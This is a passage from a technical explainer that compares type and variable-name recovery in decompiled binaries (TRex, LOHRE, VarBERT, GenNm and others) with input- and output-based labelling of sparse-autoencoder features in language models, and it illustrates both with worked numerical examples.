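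Bosamiya, Woo and Parno (2025) give that reason for returning to deduction in *TRex*. They also question whether a tool should try to recover the source types at all. In one of their examples, a function that returns `&x[i]`, the address of the `i`th character after `x`, compiles to the same instructions as one that returns `a + b` for two 64-bit integers. Similarly, a function that flips the bits of an 8-bit value compiles to the same instructions as one that flips the bits of a 32-bit value. Only the callers of such a function might show which version the programmer wrote.

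TRex therefore starts by recording what the program does with each value. For `a3`, this record would contain little more than an equality test on 8 bits. TRex chooses a familiar C type only at the end, in a step called type rounding. If a program adds, subtracts, multiplies and shifts a 64-bit value but never divides it, TRex may still display it as a 64-bit integer, a type that also allows division. TRex gave better types than Ghidra for 123 of 125 test programs, and its average score was 23.25% higher. Bosamiya and colleagues designed the score themselves to reflect what reverse engineers want, because they don't accept source types as the only right answer, so the score can't be compared with Retypd's distances.

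### Running the program to check a layout

*LOHRE* (Jiang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) combines a language model with execution, mainly to recover structures, whose layouts are harder to infer than the types of single values. The language model proposes a layout, and LOHRE tests an uncertain field by running the function twice in an emulator, a program that imitates the processor. One run uses an input built from the proposed layout, and the other replaces the field with one of a different type but the same size.

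In Jiang and colleagues' worked example, a function searches a hash table, and an 8-byte field at offset 8 could be either a number or a pointer to another structure. When LOHRE supplies a pointer, the function follows it, finds an entry and returns normally, but when LOHRE supplies a number, the function crashes because it tries to use the number as an address. The field is therefore very likely a pointer. Without such a check, the language model Idioms misidentified the same hash table as a tree and produced a structure to match.

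LOHRE measures how far a run $r$ got by its depth,

$$d(r) = |B(r)| + N(r)$$

where $B(r)$ is the set of different code blocks that ran and $N(r)$ is the number of calls to outside functions. An input with the wrong type often fails an early check and so has a low depth. But a bad input can also lead into a long error-handling routine. In the RealType test set, 9.7% of incorrect replacements increased the depth, and another 28.0% left it unchanged. LOHRE therefore also records how the program used the field, for instance whether it served as an address.

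Jiang and colleagues count a structure as correct if its size and the positions and types of its members match the source. By that measure, LOHRE recovered 57.85% of the structures in RealType, averaged over four levels of compiler optimization. With execution switched off, this fell to 19.28%. On a set of Windows functions, it fell from 35.6% to 9.2%. These drops are good evidence that execution helps, because everything else about the system stayed the same. But Jiang and colleagues say explicitly that the feedback from execution doesn't prove a type correct. Emulation also failed in 16.2% of the RealType cases, leaving LOHRE with only its static analysis.

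### Sound and plausible inferences

An inference is sound if it holds on every run of the program under assumptions that an analyst can state. If the disassembler has decoded `sub_401136` correctly, every run that reaches the load instruction uses `a1 + i` as an address. To conclude that `a1` is a pointer, the analyst must also assume that the parameter has the same type in every call, because the loop never runs when `a2` is zero, and a caller could then pass anything as `a1`. A plausible inference is one that is usually right, such as the guess that a byte in a loop like this is unsigned.

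Type inferences can be unsound even when they are based on watching the program run. Lee and colleagues gave their `strlen` example to REWARDS, a tool that infers types from recorded runs. When `buf` contained a string, REWARDS identified all three variables correctly. When `buf` was null, the program never called `strlen`, and REWARDS determined only that `buf` and `c` were 32-bit values and that `out` was a pointer.

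Retypd and TRex both apply rules of thumb last. Retypd solves its constraints first, then uses the rules to turn the results into readable C, so a bad rule can make the C output worse but can't add a false constraint to the solver. Its bounds still contained the source type only 95% of the time. One reason is that no disassembler can be perfect on every program, so some constraints come from misread code. Another is that the source sometimes declares a less specific type than the program uses. Noonan and colleagues found a chat program that declared parameters with generic Windows types and immediately converted them to more specific ones, so Retypd was penalized for inferring the types the program actually used.

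Retypd's output sometimes comes close to a name. In one example, a function follows a linked list to its last entry and passes an integer field from that entry to `close`, which closes an open file. Retypd labels the field with the tag `#FileDescriptor`, the usual term for a number that identifies an open file. The programmer had called it `handle`. The tag describes the field well, but somebody had attached it to `close` in advance, and Retypd traced it back to the field. It could not have come from the arithmetic or the memory accesses alone.

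An analyst could identify a password in the same way if the program passed it to a Windows logon function whose documentation describes that parameter as a password. Without such a call, type inference can prove that a value is the address of some bytes, but never that the bytes are a password. A program can read, copy and compare a password with the same instructions it uses for a file name. `sub_401136` could equally well count commas in a spreadsheet row or the letter "a" in "banana". LOHRE also did better on types than on names, matching 56.35% of variable types on RealType but only 31.50% of variable names. Part of that gap is due to strict marking, since `readInput` counted as wrong if the source had `read_input`.

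Feature 20817 gives an analyst even less to infer a type from. The autoencoder uses every feature's activation in the same way, so all features would get the same type. To describe a feature by its use, the analyst has to look at how its direction changes the model's predictions.

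## Describing a feature by its effect on the model's output

On this view, the meaning of feature 20817 is how the rest of the model uses it. The passages about permits and yoghurt show only what activates the feature, which is what an input-based description covers. An output-based description covers what the model then becomes more likely to write, and the passages don't show whether that is "expired", a date or a change of subject. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai et al., 2025) treats a component's triggers and its downstream effects as separate things to explain.

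Describing a feature by its output can give a quite different label from describing it by its input. In Google's Gemma-2 2B, one dictionary feature is most active on words such as "Inauguration", "Election" and "funeral", according to the blog post *Enhancing Automated Interpretability Pipelines with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions*. The words most associated with its output are "week", "weekend", "day", "month" and "year". An analyst might label the feature "events" from the inputs alone, or "units of time" from the outputs alone. With both, the analyst can see that the feature makes a unit of time more likely after a word for an event, as in "election year".

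Similarly, where a program gets a value does not determine how it uses the value, or vice versa. For example, a binary may read a number from a file and then use it as the size of a buffer.

### From a direction to a list of words

Gur-Arieh, Mayan and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions*, propose two ways to produce output-based descriptions automatically. Both depend on how a language model turns activations into predictions. For each token of text, the model keeps a list of numbers called the residual stream, and every layer reads this list and adds its results to it. After the last layer, the model normalises the list, or rescales it to a standard size, and multiplies it by the unembedding, a matrix with one row for each token in the vocabulary. This gives every token a score, or logit, and tokens with higher logits are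 more likely to come next.

An active feature adds some multiple of its direction to the running list. The first method, VocabProj (short for vocabulary projection), skips all the layers in between and treats the direction as if it were the whole list at the end:

$$w = W_U\,\text{LayerNorm}(v_f)$$

Here $v_f$ is the feature's direction, LayerNorm is the final normalisation, $W_U$ is the unembedding, and $w$ contains one score per token.

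Suppose feature 20817 has the direction (1, −1, 1, −1), in a model with only four numbers per token. Its mean is 0 and its standard deviation is 1, so a plain normalisation leaves it unchanged. With invented rows for five tokens, the projection gives these scores:

| Token | Row of $W_U$ | Score |
| --- | --- | --- |
| expired | (0.8, −0.7, 0.9, −0.2) | 2.6 |
| invalid | (0.9, −0.6, 0.4, −0.5) | 2.4 |
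| renew | (0.5, −0.3, 0.6, −0.1) | 1.5 |
| minutes | (0.4, 0.5, 0.2, 0.1) | 0.0 |
| permanent | (−0.7, 0.4, −0.6, 0.2) | −1.9 |

The score for "expired" is 0.8 + 0.7 + 0.9 + 0.2 = 2.6. Odds grow exponentially with logits, so adding 2.6 to the logit of "expired" and nothing to that of "minutes" multiplies the odds of "expired" over "minutes" by about 13. The scores fit "things that stop being valid" better than "time limits", which helps choose between two descriptions that the top passages left open. Gur-Arieh and colleagues take the 50 highest-scoring and 50 lowest-scoring tokens and have GPT-4o mini write a description from them.

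Their other method, TokenChange, runs the model on 32 random passages of 32 tokens each, once normally and once with the feature held at a high value. It then averages the change in each token's logit over all 1,024 positions and gives the most affected tokens to the explainer. Because the feature's effect passes through the later layers, TokenChange can pick up indirect effects that the projection misses. But the average doesn't distinguish a large effect in a few contexts from a small effect in all of them. If the logit of "expired" rises by 3 after "Your passport has" and doesn't move at two positions in a cake recipe, the average is 1, the same as for a token that rises by 1 at all three positions.

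### Testing the descriptions

Gur-Arieh and colleagues compared these descriptions with the usual kind, which an explainer writes from the passages that most strongly activate a feature. They sampled 9,600 dictionary features from Gemma-2 2B, Llama-3.1 8B and GPT-2 small, and 2,560 neurons from instruction-tuned Llama-3.1 8B.

For the input test, another language model, Gemini 1.5 Pro, read a description and wrote five sentences that should activate the feature and five that should not. The description passed if the feature was more active, on average, on the first five sentences than on the other five. For the output test, the researchers set the feature to several values while the model continued openings such as "I think", and did the same with two random features. GPT-4o mini then picked which of the three sets of text matched the description, so a random guess would be right a third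 of the time.

This table shows the percentage of descriptions that passed. The dictionary features in it come from the residual stream.

| Evidence given to the explainer | Gemma-2 features: input | output | Llama-3.1 features: input | output | Llama-3.1 neurons: input | output |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Top passages | 56.6 | 49.2 | 30.3 | 71.8 | 85.6 | 36.9 |
| VocabProj tokens | 50.1 | 56.5 | 18.2 | 64.2 | 71.2 | 45.8 |
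| TokenChange tokens | 44.7 | 54.9 | 21.4 | 72.0 | 74.0 | 43.8 |
| All three, in one description | 66.6 | 64.9 | 36.0 | 71.2 | 86.2 | 41.8 |
| Three descriptions joined together | 57.7 | 66.9 | 28.5 | 75.4 | 84.9 | 44.6 |

For the Gemma features, a single description based on all three kinds of evidence beat the best single method by 10 points on the input test and about 8 on the output test. Labels written from top passages were usually right about when a neuron is active, but they passed the output test only 36.9% of the time, barely better than guessing. The best labels for neurons passed it 45.8% of the time. Gur-Arieh and colleagues suggest that these layers change the residual stream only gradually, which would make their effects harder to see in the text.

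Gur-Arieh and colleagues also write that output-based methods do best on the output test for all models, but their results include exceptions. On the Llama-3.1 features, labels from top passages clearly outscored VocabProj and tied with TokenChange. Combining the evidence therefore usually helps, but labels from output evidence alone don't always describe a feature's effect on outputs better than labels from top passages do. Wording matters too, since joined descriptions did better on outputs and single ones did better on inputs when both used the same evidence.

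The researchers also read pairs of descriptions for 100 Gemma features, one from top passages and one from VocabProj, using only descriptions that had passed both tests. The two were similar in 41% of pairs. In 23% they described different aspects that fit together, as with the events and units of time, and in another 23% the VocabProj description was more general. The remaining 13% had no clear relation, even though both descriptions had passed. A feature can apparently have accurate descriptions of its inputs and its outputs with no obvious connection between them.

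VocabProj also works for dead features, which never become active on the text researchers use for the analysis and so have no top passages. In some Gemma-2 dictionaries, as many as 29% of features are dead. Gur-Arieh and colleagues built prompts for 1,850 dead features from the tokens and descriptions that the two output-based methods produced. The prompts activated 62% of the dead features from the residual stream, but only 9.1% of those from the layers that contain neurons. These results are better evidence for the tokens than for the descriptions, because a prompt with a start-of-text marker and a single token was enough in 73% of the successes, while sentences written by a language model worked in only 12%.

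Both methods can describe a feature only through tokens in the vocabulary, which is awkward for a feature that tracks, say, a token's position in the text. *Self-explaining SAE features* avoids this by giving the model a prompt such as "What is the meaning of the word 'X'?", replacing the activations at "X" with the feature's direction, and letting the model complete the answer. The answer can be a whole phrase, but it shows how the model interprets the direction in place of a word, which may differ from what the feature does in ordinary text. *SAEVerbalizer* (2026) also generates explanations from a feature's direction. In *automating interpretability with agents 2*, a labeling agent can check several kinds of evidence while it revises a label, including the tokens that the feature promotes and what the model writes when the agent changes the feature's activation.

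### How this differs from type inference

Type inference and output-based description both infer meaning from use, and both need a starting point whose meaning is already known. In a binary, this is often a call to a documented function, such as the call to `close` that let Retypd tag a field as a file descriptor. In a language model, it is the vocabulary, because each row of the unembedding belongs to a known token. The network analyst has an advantage here, because the projection can suggest words for any feature whose direction lines up with a group of related tokens, while many variables in a binary never reach a call that would identify them.

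In other respects the binary is easier, because each machine operation has a fixed meaning from which an analyst can deduce a type. The arithmetic in a network is just as well defined, but a layer can add any direction to any other and multiply the result by any weights, so the operations applied to a feature don't rule out any interpretation of it. The analyst therefore has no type constraints to solve and must measure the size of each effect.

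TokenChange measures effects only on the inputs it is given, much as REWARDS inferred types only from the runs it recorded. A thousand positions of random text may never mention an expired permit. TokenChange also holds the feature at a high value in text where it would normally be inactive, so the model may respond in a way it never does on its own. *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 138 studies, warns that an edit can change a model's answer through a route the model did not use before.

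A feature's effect on the output also depends on everything else in the residual stream. Normalisation rescales the whole stream, so if the rest of it is twice as large, a small contribution from feature 20817 moves the logits only about half as much. Later attention heads may carry the contribution to other tokens, and later neurons may strengthen or cancel it. In a program, by contrast, a value passed to `strlen` must be the address of some characters, whatever the other variables contain.

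These difficulties are greatest in early layers, because a direction written there has to pass through most of the model's layers before it reaches the unembedding, and VocabProj ignores them. An early feature may only detect the current token and pass that information to later layers, without promoting any words. Gur-Arieh and colleagues found that VocabProj did worse on the output test in early layers and improved with depth.

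### Reading the weights directly

Researchers have all of an open model's weights, just as reverse engineers have all of a binary's instructions, so they should be able to work out a feature's role without choosing sample texts. Liu and Deng (2026) take this approach in *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?*, where they treat a dictionary feature as a pair of directions. The encoder direction determines when the feature is active, and the decoder direction is what the feature adds to the residual stream. Multiplying the decoder direction by the unembedding gives the tokens that the feature should promote, as in VocabProj. Multiplying the encoder direction by the embedding, the matrix that turns incoming tokens into lists of numbers, gives the tokens that should activate the feature.

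In Llama-3.1 8B, these two calculations are useful in different parts of the model. In the first layers, many features have a coherent list of input tokens, but almost none have a coherent list of output tokens. Coherent input lists are rare after the first third of the model, and in the final layer more than half of the features have coherent output lists. The weights can therefore be used to describe many early features, but only by their input tokens. Gur-Arieh and colleagues had tried the same input calculation and rejected it because its descriptions scored lower. But they tested it on only 140 features from all layers of three models, so they could easily have missed an advantage limited to early layers.

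In Gemma-2, which uses the same matrix for embedding and unembedding, the two calculations give similar results. On average, about a quarter of its features have coherent output tokens, with the highest shares in the earliest and latest layers. Liu and Deng count output tokens as coherent only if the top ten have similar spellings and similar embeddings, and the scores are concentrated on a few tokens. In Gemma-2 9B, the average ranges from 50.5% with looser cutoffs to 10.0% with stricter ones, although the pattern across layers stays much the same. Lists such as "trust", "distrust" and "mistrust" also meet the spelling rule more easily than "expired", "void" and "lapsed", which have an equally clear theme.

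Liu and Deng checked the output calculation by switching off features that met these requirements. Depending on the layer, the logit of the feature's top token changed by a median of 0.8 to 7.1, compared with at most 0.13 for features of similar size that failed them. This is strong evidence that the calculation finds tokens the feature affects. But they report only the size of the change, not whether the logit rose or fell, so the result doesn't confirm that the feature promotes the token. For Llama, they ran this check only from layer 16 onward, where the output calculation already works fairly well.

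The weights also show effects that a list of tokens would not suggest. An attention head compares a query from the current token with a key from each earlier token to determine which earlier tokens to use. Liu and Deng multiplied decoder directions by the query and key weights of the next layer, and found features that strongly influence where particular heads attend. When they switched off features that shape queries, the targeted attention typically changed at least 43 times as much as when they switched off comparison features. For features that shape keys, it typically changed at least 9 times as much. A useful label for such a feature might be "makes this head attend to the subject of the sentence", even if the feature doesn't promote any recognisable words.

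Each of these calculations covers a single step: into the feature, out to the vocabulary, or on to the next attention layer. The results are approximate, because Liu and Deng normalise each feature by itself, whereas the model normalises the whole residual stream. Longer paths are harder to follow, because each layer combines the feature's direction with everything else in the residual stream, and the result depends on the text. To follow feature 20817 through twenty more layers, an analyst would need a particular sentence as well as all the weights. Types in a program are easier to follow, since a copied value normally keeps its type and a tool can trace that type through many functions without running them.

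## Predicting names with models trained on existing code

The instructions in `sub_401136` aren't enough to determine whether its third argument should be called `target`, `delimiter` or `newline`. But programmers tend to choose similar names in similar code. When a C function takes the address of some bytes and a number that limits a loop over them, the number is very often called `len`, `size` or `n`. A model trained on many such functions can suggest `len` for `a2` without proving anything about it. The argument for this approach is that names are a matter of convention, so the names programmers chose in similar code are the right kind of evidence.

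Most research on recovering names now uses models trained on existing code. *A Systematic Survey of Decompilation* (2026) counts 30 studies that train a model for this purpose, 11 that use classical methods, and one that only prompts an existing language model. In *Len or index or count, anything but v1*, Pal, Bajaj and colleagues (2024) consider this approach most promising for functions that nobody has analysed before, since signatures already cover known libraries.

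### From fixed rules to learned names

Earlier tools used rules to name variables. Abusabha and Hwang cite DREAM, a decompiler that can name the arguments of the string-copying function `strcpy` after their roles as source and destination. Such rules are easy to understand but cover few cases. A rule about library calls doesn't apply to `sub_401136`, which makes no calls.

According to Pal and colleagues, DEBIN (2018) was the first system to predict missing debug information with machine learning. It works on an intermediate form of the machine code and predicts names and types together. It represents the program as a graph of related elements and picks the names that fit best together. In `count_byte`, naming `a2` `len` would make `buf` more likely for `a1`, and DEBIN could choose that pair even if `n` fitted `a2` slightly better on its own.

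Lacomis and colleagues' DIRE, from 2019, works on decompiler output instead. Its neural network takes in the text of the code and its syntax tree, which shows how the expressions nest. In the tree for `*(a1 + i)`, both variables sit under the addition, which sits under the memory read. Chen and colleagues' later DIRTY predicts types as well as names. It uses a transformer, the kind of network behind current language models, and also takes in each variable's size and location, which help rule out types that wouldn't fit, such as a four-byte integer for an eight-byte variable.

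DIRE and DIRTY build each name piece by piece. Pal and colleagues noticed that this often produces faulty names, such as `fire_fire_fire_fire_fire_fire`. Their system, VarBERT, fills in each blank with a name from a fixed list.

### Making the training pairs

Researchers train all of these systems on decompiled functions paired with the names the programmers used. They compile open-source programs with debug information, which includes the names, then decompile each program before and after stripping it and match the variables between the two versions. For `count_byte`, the result would be the listing of `sub_401136` and a list that maps `a1` to `buf`, `a2` to `len` and so on.

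Types in the debug information change the decompiler's output. In one of Pal and colleagues' examples, a line that assigns to `clos.fmtfun` when types are present assigns to `v3[0]` when they aren't. A model trained on the first version would learn from code that looks unlike the decompiled code of a stripped binary. Pal and colleagues therefore rewrote the debug information to keep the names but replace the types with plain numeric ones. The named and stripped listings then matched almost perfectly.

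VarBERT also learns from the source code of 5.2 million C functions, which is easier to collect because it doesn't have to be compiled. The model is first trained to fill in random blanks in this source code, then blanks where variable names were, and is finally trained on decompiled code. Reusing earlier training for a related task is called transfer learning. On optimized programs decompiled with IDA, VarBERT predicted the exact original name 54.4% of the time with all these stages, compared with 39.8% when trained on decompiled code alone.

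### How `a2` becomes `len`

VarBERT starts on `sub_401136` by replacing its variables with blanks. The body then looks like this:

```c
____ = 0;
for ( ____ = 0; ____ < ____; ++____ )
{
  if ( *(_BYTE *)(____ + ____) == ____ )
    ++____;
}
return ____;
```

The model splits the text into tokens and can process 800 at a time, so this function fits in one pass. Longer functions must be split into pieces. Six transformer layers represent each token as 512 numbers and update these using the tokens on both sides. The final numbers at the blank for `a2`, after the `<` sign, can therefore reflect both the comparison before it and the memory read and return statement after it.

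The model uses these numbers to compute a score $x_v$ for every name $v$ on its list. The list contains the 50,000 most common variable names from the source code, plus frequent names from the decompiled training programs. It then turns the scores into probabilities:

$$P(v)=\frac{e^{x_v}}{\sum_u e^{x_u}}$$

The sum runs over all the names on the list. With invented scores, the blank for `a2` might come out like this:

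| Name | Score $x_v$ | $e^{x_v}$ | Probability |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| `len` | 4.0 | 54.6 | 55% |
| `size` | 3.0 | 20.1 | 20% |
| `n` | 2.6 | 13.5 | 13% |
| `count` | 1.2 | 3.3 | 3% |
| All other names together | | 8.5 | 9% |

VarBERT would propose `len`. During training, the penalty for a prediction is $-\ln P(v)$, where $v$ is the name the programmer used. In this example, the penalty would be 0.6 if the programmer wrote `len` and 2.0 if the programmer wrote `n`, although `n` describes the value just as well. Over millions of blanks, these penalties push the probabilities towards how often programmers chose each name in similar code.

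After the same step for the other variables, an analyst might see this:

```c
__int64 __fastcall sub_401136(__int64 buf, unsigned __int64 len, char c)
{
  __int64 count;
  unsigned __int64 i;

  count = 0;
  for ( i = 0; i < len; ++i )
  {
    if ( *(_BYTE *)(buf + i) == c )
      ++count;
  }
  return count;
}
```

The function keeps its placeholder because VarBERT names only variables. It also predicts whether each variable existed in the source or was added by the decompiler, and these predictions are right roughly 80% to 90% of the time. A test for exact matches would mark `c` as wrong because the programmer wrote `target`.

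The real results contain many near-misses of this kind. In unoptimized programs, VarBERT gave the right name to 67.5% of the variables that programmers had called `len`, and called another 6% of them `size` or `n`. It was right for 59.2% of the variables that programmers had called `buffer`, and its most common wrong answer was `buf`.

### Test functions that were also in the training data

The earlier systems' overall published accuracies were much higher than their accuracies on new code. In DIRTY's evaluation, DIRE predicted 57.5% of names exactly and DIRTY predicted 66.4%. On functions absent from the training data, DIRE's accuracy fell to 31.8% and DIRTY's to 36.9%. Both research teams knew about the problem and had also published lower figures for unseen functions.

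Pal and colleagues found that 65.5% of the test functions in DIRTY's data set were also in its training set. If these repeated functions contained about the same share of the test variables, DIRTY must have been right on roughly 82% of those variables to reach 66.4% overall. The overlap in DIRE's data set was larger, at 79.9%.

The duplicates came from GitHub, where people often upload copies of the same project. In DIRTY's list of projects, 379 users had a repository called "linux". DIRE's developers tried to remove identical files by comparing hashes, but debug information includes the path of the source file, so copies of the same code in different folders had different hashes and stayed in the dataset.

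A model that remembers a function from training does the same job as FLIRT, but without FLIRT's safeguards against false matches. Its score on such functions is weak evidence of how well it would name the variables of a new program.

Pal and colleagues removed exact duplicates from a new data set, VarCorpus, and trained all three systems on part of it. VarBERT predicted 50.7% of names exactly, DIRTY 38.0% and DIRE 35.9%. DIRTY's figure is too high because it counts as correct the cases where DIRTY left a decompiler's own variable, such as `v2`, under the name `v2`. A footnote gives a corrected figure of 18.55%. *A Memorization Floor for LLM Refinement of Decompiled Code* (2026) cites a result of up to 84.15% for a 2021 version of VarBERT. The best result on VarCorpus was 60.1%, but the two data sets differ, so duplicates may not explain the whole gap.

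Even with duplicates removed, VarBERT scored higher when functions from the same program could appear in both the training and test sets. Its accuracy on optimized programs was 54.4% in that test, but fell to 42.4% when whole programs were kept apart.

*Unleashing the Power of Generative Model in Recovering Variable Names* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) describes one way the looser split can reveal answers to a model. Decompilers often name global data after its address. If a training function pairs `gword_409abc` with the answer `message`, the model can repeat `message` when that placeholder appears in a test function from the same program.

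Xu and colleagues (2025) kept each program's functions entirely in either the training set or the test set, and discarded test functions that closely resembled training functions. Their system, GenNm, still did much better on programs from projects it had partly seen in training. Its precision, the share of words in its suggestions that matched a word in the original name, was 44.7% on those programs and 29.5% on programs from other projects. An analyst can therefore expect better names for a new program by a familiar group of malware developers than for one by an unfamiliar group.

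### Rare names and names built from pieces

More than half of the variable names in these data sets appear only once, while 0.1% of them appear over a thousand times. A system that picks names from a list does badly on such data because it cannot pick a name that isn't on the list and was trained on too few examples of many that are. Xu and colleagues report that VarBERT's precision on VarCorpus fell from 31.8% to 13.5% for rare names, defined as those that appeared one to ten times in training. DIRE's identical 31.8% score in the leakage test is an unrelated result.

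One of their examples is a function that sends a network packet. It clears a block of memory with `memset`, fills in a header at the start of the block, and passes the header and its length to another function. The programmer called the block `packet` and the length `ip_hdrlen`. VarBERT predicted `buffer` and `duk_len`. In the training data, `buffer` was the first argument of `memset` more than 500 times and `packet` only 25 times, so `buffer` was the more likely choice based on frequency. The name `ip_hdrlen` never appeared in the training data, and `duk` came from an unrelated program.

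GenNm starts from a language model already trained on code, such as CodeGemma-2B, and builds names from smaller pieces. It can produce `ip_hdrlen` without having seen that name, because `ip`, `hdr` and `len` are all common. Xu and colleagues found that more than 95% of rare names consist of common pieces.

GenNm also uses the surrounding functions. It first names the variables in each function separately, then predicts again using the named calls from the function's callers and the named parameters of the functions it calls. In the packet example, the called function computes a checksum, and GenNm had already used its body to name the parameters `ip_hdr` and `ip_hdrlen`, so it chose `ip_hdr` over `tcp_hdr` and `udp_hdr` for the header in the calling function. Similarly, if a caller of `sub_401136` had variables named `row` and `num_columns`, `delimiter` would become a more likely name for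 `a3`. GenNm repeats this for several rounds, then picks the candidate most consistent with the names of connected variables.

A further training stage reduces the bias towards common names. Xu and colleagues run the partly trained model on its own training functions and sample 20 suggestions for each. They look for pairs in which one suggestion, $b$, is much closer to the original name than another, $w$, and train the model to reduce

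$$L=-\log\sigma\!\left(\beta\log\frac{P(b)}{P_0(b)}-\beta\log\frac{P(w)}{P_0(w)}\right)$$

Here $P$ is the probability under the model being trained and $P_0$ the probability under a frozen copy from before this stage. The function $\sigma$ maps any number to between 0 and 1, and $\beta$ controls how sensitive the loss is. Suppose $b$ is `packet`, $w$ is `buffer` and $\beta$ is 1. If training doubles the probability of `packet` and halves that of `buffer`, the expression in brackets rises from 0 to $\log 4$ and the loss falls from 0.69 to 0.22. Dividing by $P_0$ keeps the model close to its earlier behaviour, so that it retains what it has learned about naming in general.

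Xu and colleagues compared GenNm with VarBERT and ReSym, which uses a large language model to name the variables in one function at a time. The table shows the precision of each on VarCorpus, in percent.

| System | Names never seen in training | Names seen 1–10 times | All names |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| VarBERT | 8.5 | 13.5 | 29.8 |
| ReSym | 17.3 | 20.4 | 31.7 |
| GenNm | 22.8 | 27.1 | 41.2 |

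Composing names clearly helps, since ReSym and GenNm both do it and both beat VarBERT by a wide margin on unseen names. Using context contributed most to GenNm's lead over ReSym in a separate test on other data. But even GenNm gets most of the words wrong when the original name is unseen, as it was for 16% of the variables in the test.

Xu and colleagues also tried GenNm on real malware that receives commands from a remote server. It renamed two placeholders to `cmd_ptr` and `matched_cmd`, which help a reader find the loop that looks up and runs the commands. It also renamed `i` to `tok`, for a token of the command, but called a related length `i_len_1`, even though the listing no longer has a variable `i`.

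### Function names and rewritten functions

A function's name has to summarize what the whole function does, and an analyst sees it at every call. SymLM (2022) predicts function names from numerical representations of a function's calling context and its behaviour when it runs. *AGNOMIN* (2025) treats a name as a set of labels to predict together, and is designed to work for any type of processor. Jiang, Jin and Lin (2025) argue that methods with a limited vocabulary perform poorly on unseen code, much as VarBERT does with variables. Their system, SymGen, adapts large language models to binary code and uses them to generate names instead of choosing from a list.

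Other systems rewrite the entire function. Idioms, the model that misidentified a hash table as a tree in the LOHRE example, rewrites decompiled code as new C code and defines the structures that code uses. *Decaf* (2026) also takes a decompiler's output, trains its model to produce code that compiles, and uses a second model to rank the candidates. Rewriting `count_byte` could restore its `const` and replace `*(_BYTE *)(a1 + i)` with `buf[i]`, as well as provide new names.

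Rewriting code with a model can make it much easier to read but, unlike renaming, can also change what the code does. If VarBERT gives `a2` a bad name, the loop still has the right limit. A model that rewrites the loop could change `i < len` to `i <= len`, and the function would then read one byte too many. The result would still compile and might pass many tests. *A Memorization Floor for LLM Refinement of Decompiled Code* warns that running the code cannot reveal changes on paths the tests don't reach. The paper's alternative, a tool that aligns equivalent operations in two versions of a function, did not work on the paper's inputs.

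### How general-purpose language models do

Researchers can also give a decompiled function to a general-purpose language model and ask for a name. *REBENCH* (Won, Jin and colleagues, 2026) and *REFORGE* (Koller and Schmidt, 2026) are benchmarks for such tasks. Koller and Schmidt tested seven models on functions from 15 small C programs they wrote for the purpose. The newest models were Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.1, both from autumn 2025. Each model received the decompiled code, the function's call relationships, a summary of its control flow and information about its local variables, and returned three ranked names.

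The models reproduced the original name in 1.9% to 7.1% of cases. Koller and Schmidt also scored the word overlap between the suggested and original names from 0 to 1, where `count_matches` and `count_byte` would score 0.5. The models' averages ranged from 0.18 to 0.29, and the median was zero, so more than half of the top suggestions had no word in common with the original.

Strict scoring explains part of this. For example, `matrix_multiplication` scored zero against `mat_multiply`. Koller and Schmidt used a measure of similarity in meaning to estimate that about one in seven of the zero-scoring names, or 8% of all predictions, was apt. The rest were on average no closer in meaning to the original names than randomly paired names were to each other.

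Very different models tended to do poorly on the same functions, which suggests that the code itself often lacks the information needed to name them. Once Ghidra's placeholders are excluded, the median function body contained only two meaningful words. Koller and Schmidt warn against drawing conclusions about the models' abilities from such a small, artificial collection, and newer models may do better. Real programs also contain more library calls and text strings than a small test program is likely to, and these can reveal a function's purpose.

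A model trained for the task can beat a much larger general one, at least among older models. On 1,000 functions, Xu and colleagues measured a precision of 42.7% for GenNm and 31.4% for GPT-4 with three examples in the prompt.

### Names without reasons, and when to leave a blank

An analyst can check a FLIRT match by comparing instructions, and can trace an inferred type back to the operations that imply it. Analysts can't trace a predicted name to specific evidence in the same way. For `a2`, VarBERT outputs the name `len` and a probability, which don't show whether the prediction came from the loop limit, the memory read or a pattern in the training data. A general-purpose model will write a justification if asked, but the justification is also a prediction, so the analyst still has to check it against the code.

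A tool could at least leave the placeholder in place when it is unsure. VarBERT sometimes outputs "UNK", but that usually stands for a word outside a model's vocabulary, not for weak evidence. Even as a sign that a word is outside the vocabulary, "UNK" is unreliable, since VarBERT gave it to 6.9% of the variables called `len`, one of its most frequent predictions.

Koller and Schmidt asked their models for three names per function, each with a confidence score. In all 4,837 cases, the scores followed the order in which the model had already ranked the names, so they didn't help in choosing among them. One of the lower-ranked names was better than the first for 13.6% to 26.7% of functions, depending on the model. The test doesn't show whether names with high scores are more reliable than names with low scores on other functions.

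A tool needs calibrated probabilities to decide when to abstain, meaning that about 70% of the names it predicts with 70% confidence are right. Even a calibrated probability applies to only one spelling. In the example above, a tool that displayed only names above 70% would leave `a2` blank because `len` has 55%, although `len`, `size` and `n` mean much the same thing and together have 88%. In the packet example, the training data could fully justify a high probability for `buffer`, but displaying that name could still hide the more informative one.

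## Language models that write labels for neurons and features

A dictionary can contain hundreds of thousands of features, more than people have time to study, so researchers leave most labeling to a language model called the explainer. The explainer generates a label from examples of where feature 20817 occurs, roughly as VarBERT generated a name for `a2`. It is trained on more text than any person could read, so it has a good chance of recognizing what a set of passages has in common. *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* (Paulo, Mallen and colleagues, 2024) compared a person's labels for 100 features with labels from Llama 3.1 70B, an open model from Meta. The two sets scored about the same on two tests, and the person's labels scored somewhat better on two others.

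### The procedure, applied to feature 20817

Researchers first run the model on a large sample of text and record each feature's activation at every token. Paulo and colleagues used 10 million tokens, and about 15% of the 131,000 features in a dictionary for Google's Gemma 2 9B never became active. On text closer to the dictionary's training data, only 1% stayed inactive, so whether a feature gets a label can depend on the sample.

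A program then selects some passages in which the feature is active, cuts each one to a short excerpt and marks the active tokens. Many pipelines also give the explainer the strength of each activation. *Deciphering Functions of Neurons in Vision-Language Models* (2025) rescales activations to whole numbers from 0 to 10, where 10 is the neuron's maximum. If 9.2 is the maximum for feature 20817, the explainer would receive this:

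```
1. The permit <<expires>> on 31 March unless the holder renews it.      (expires, 10)
2. The yoghurt at the back was a week past its <<sell-by>> date.        (sell-by, 9)
3. We cannot consider applications that arrive after the <<deadline>>.  (deadline, 9)
4. Your session has <<timed>> out. Please log in again.                 (timed, 8)
```

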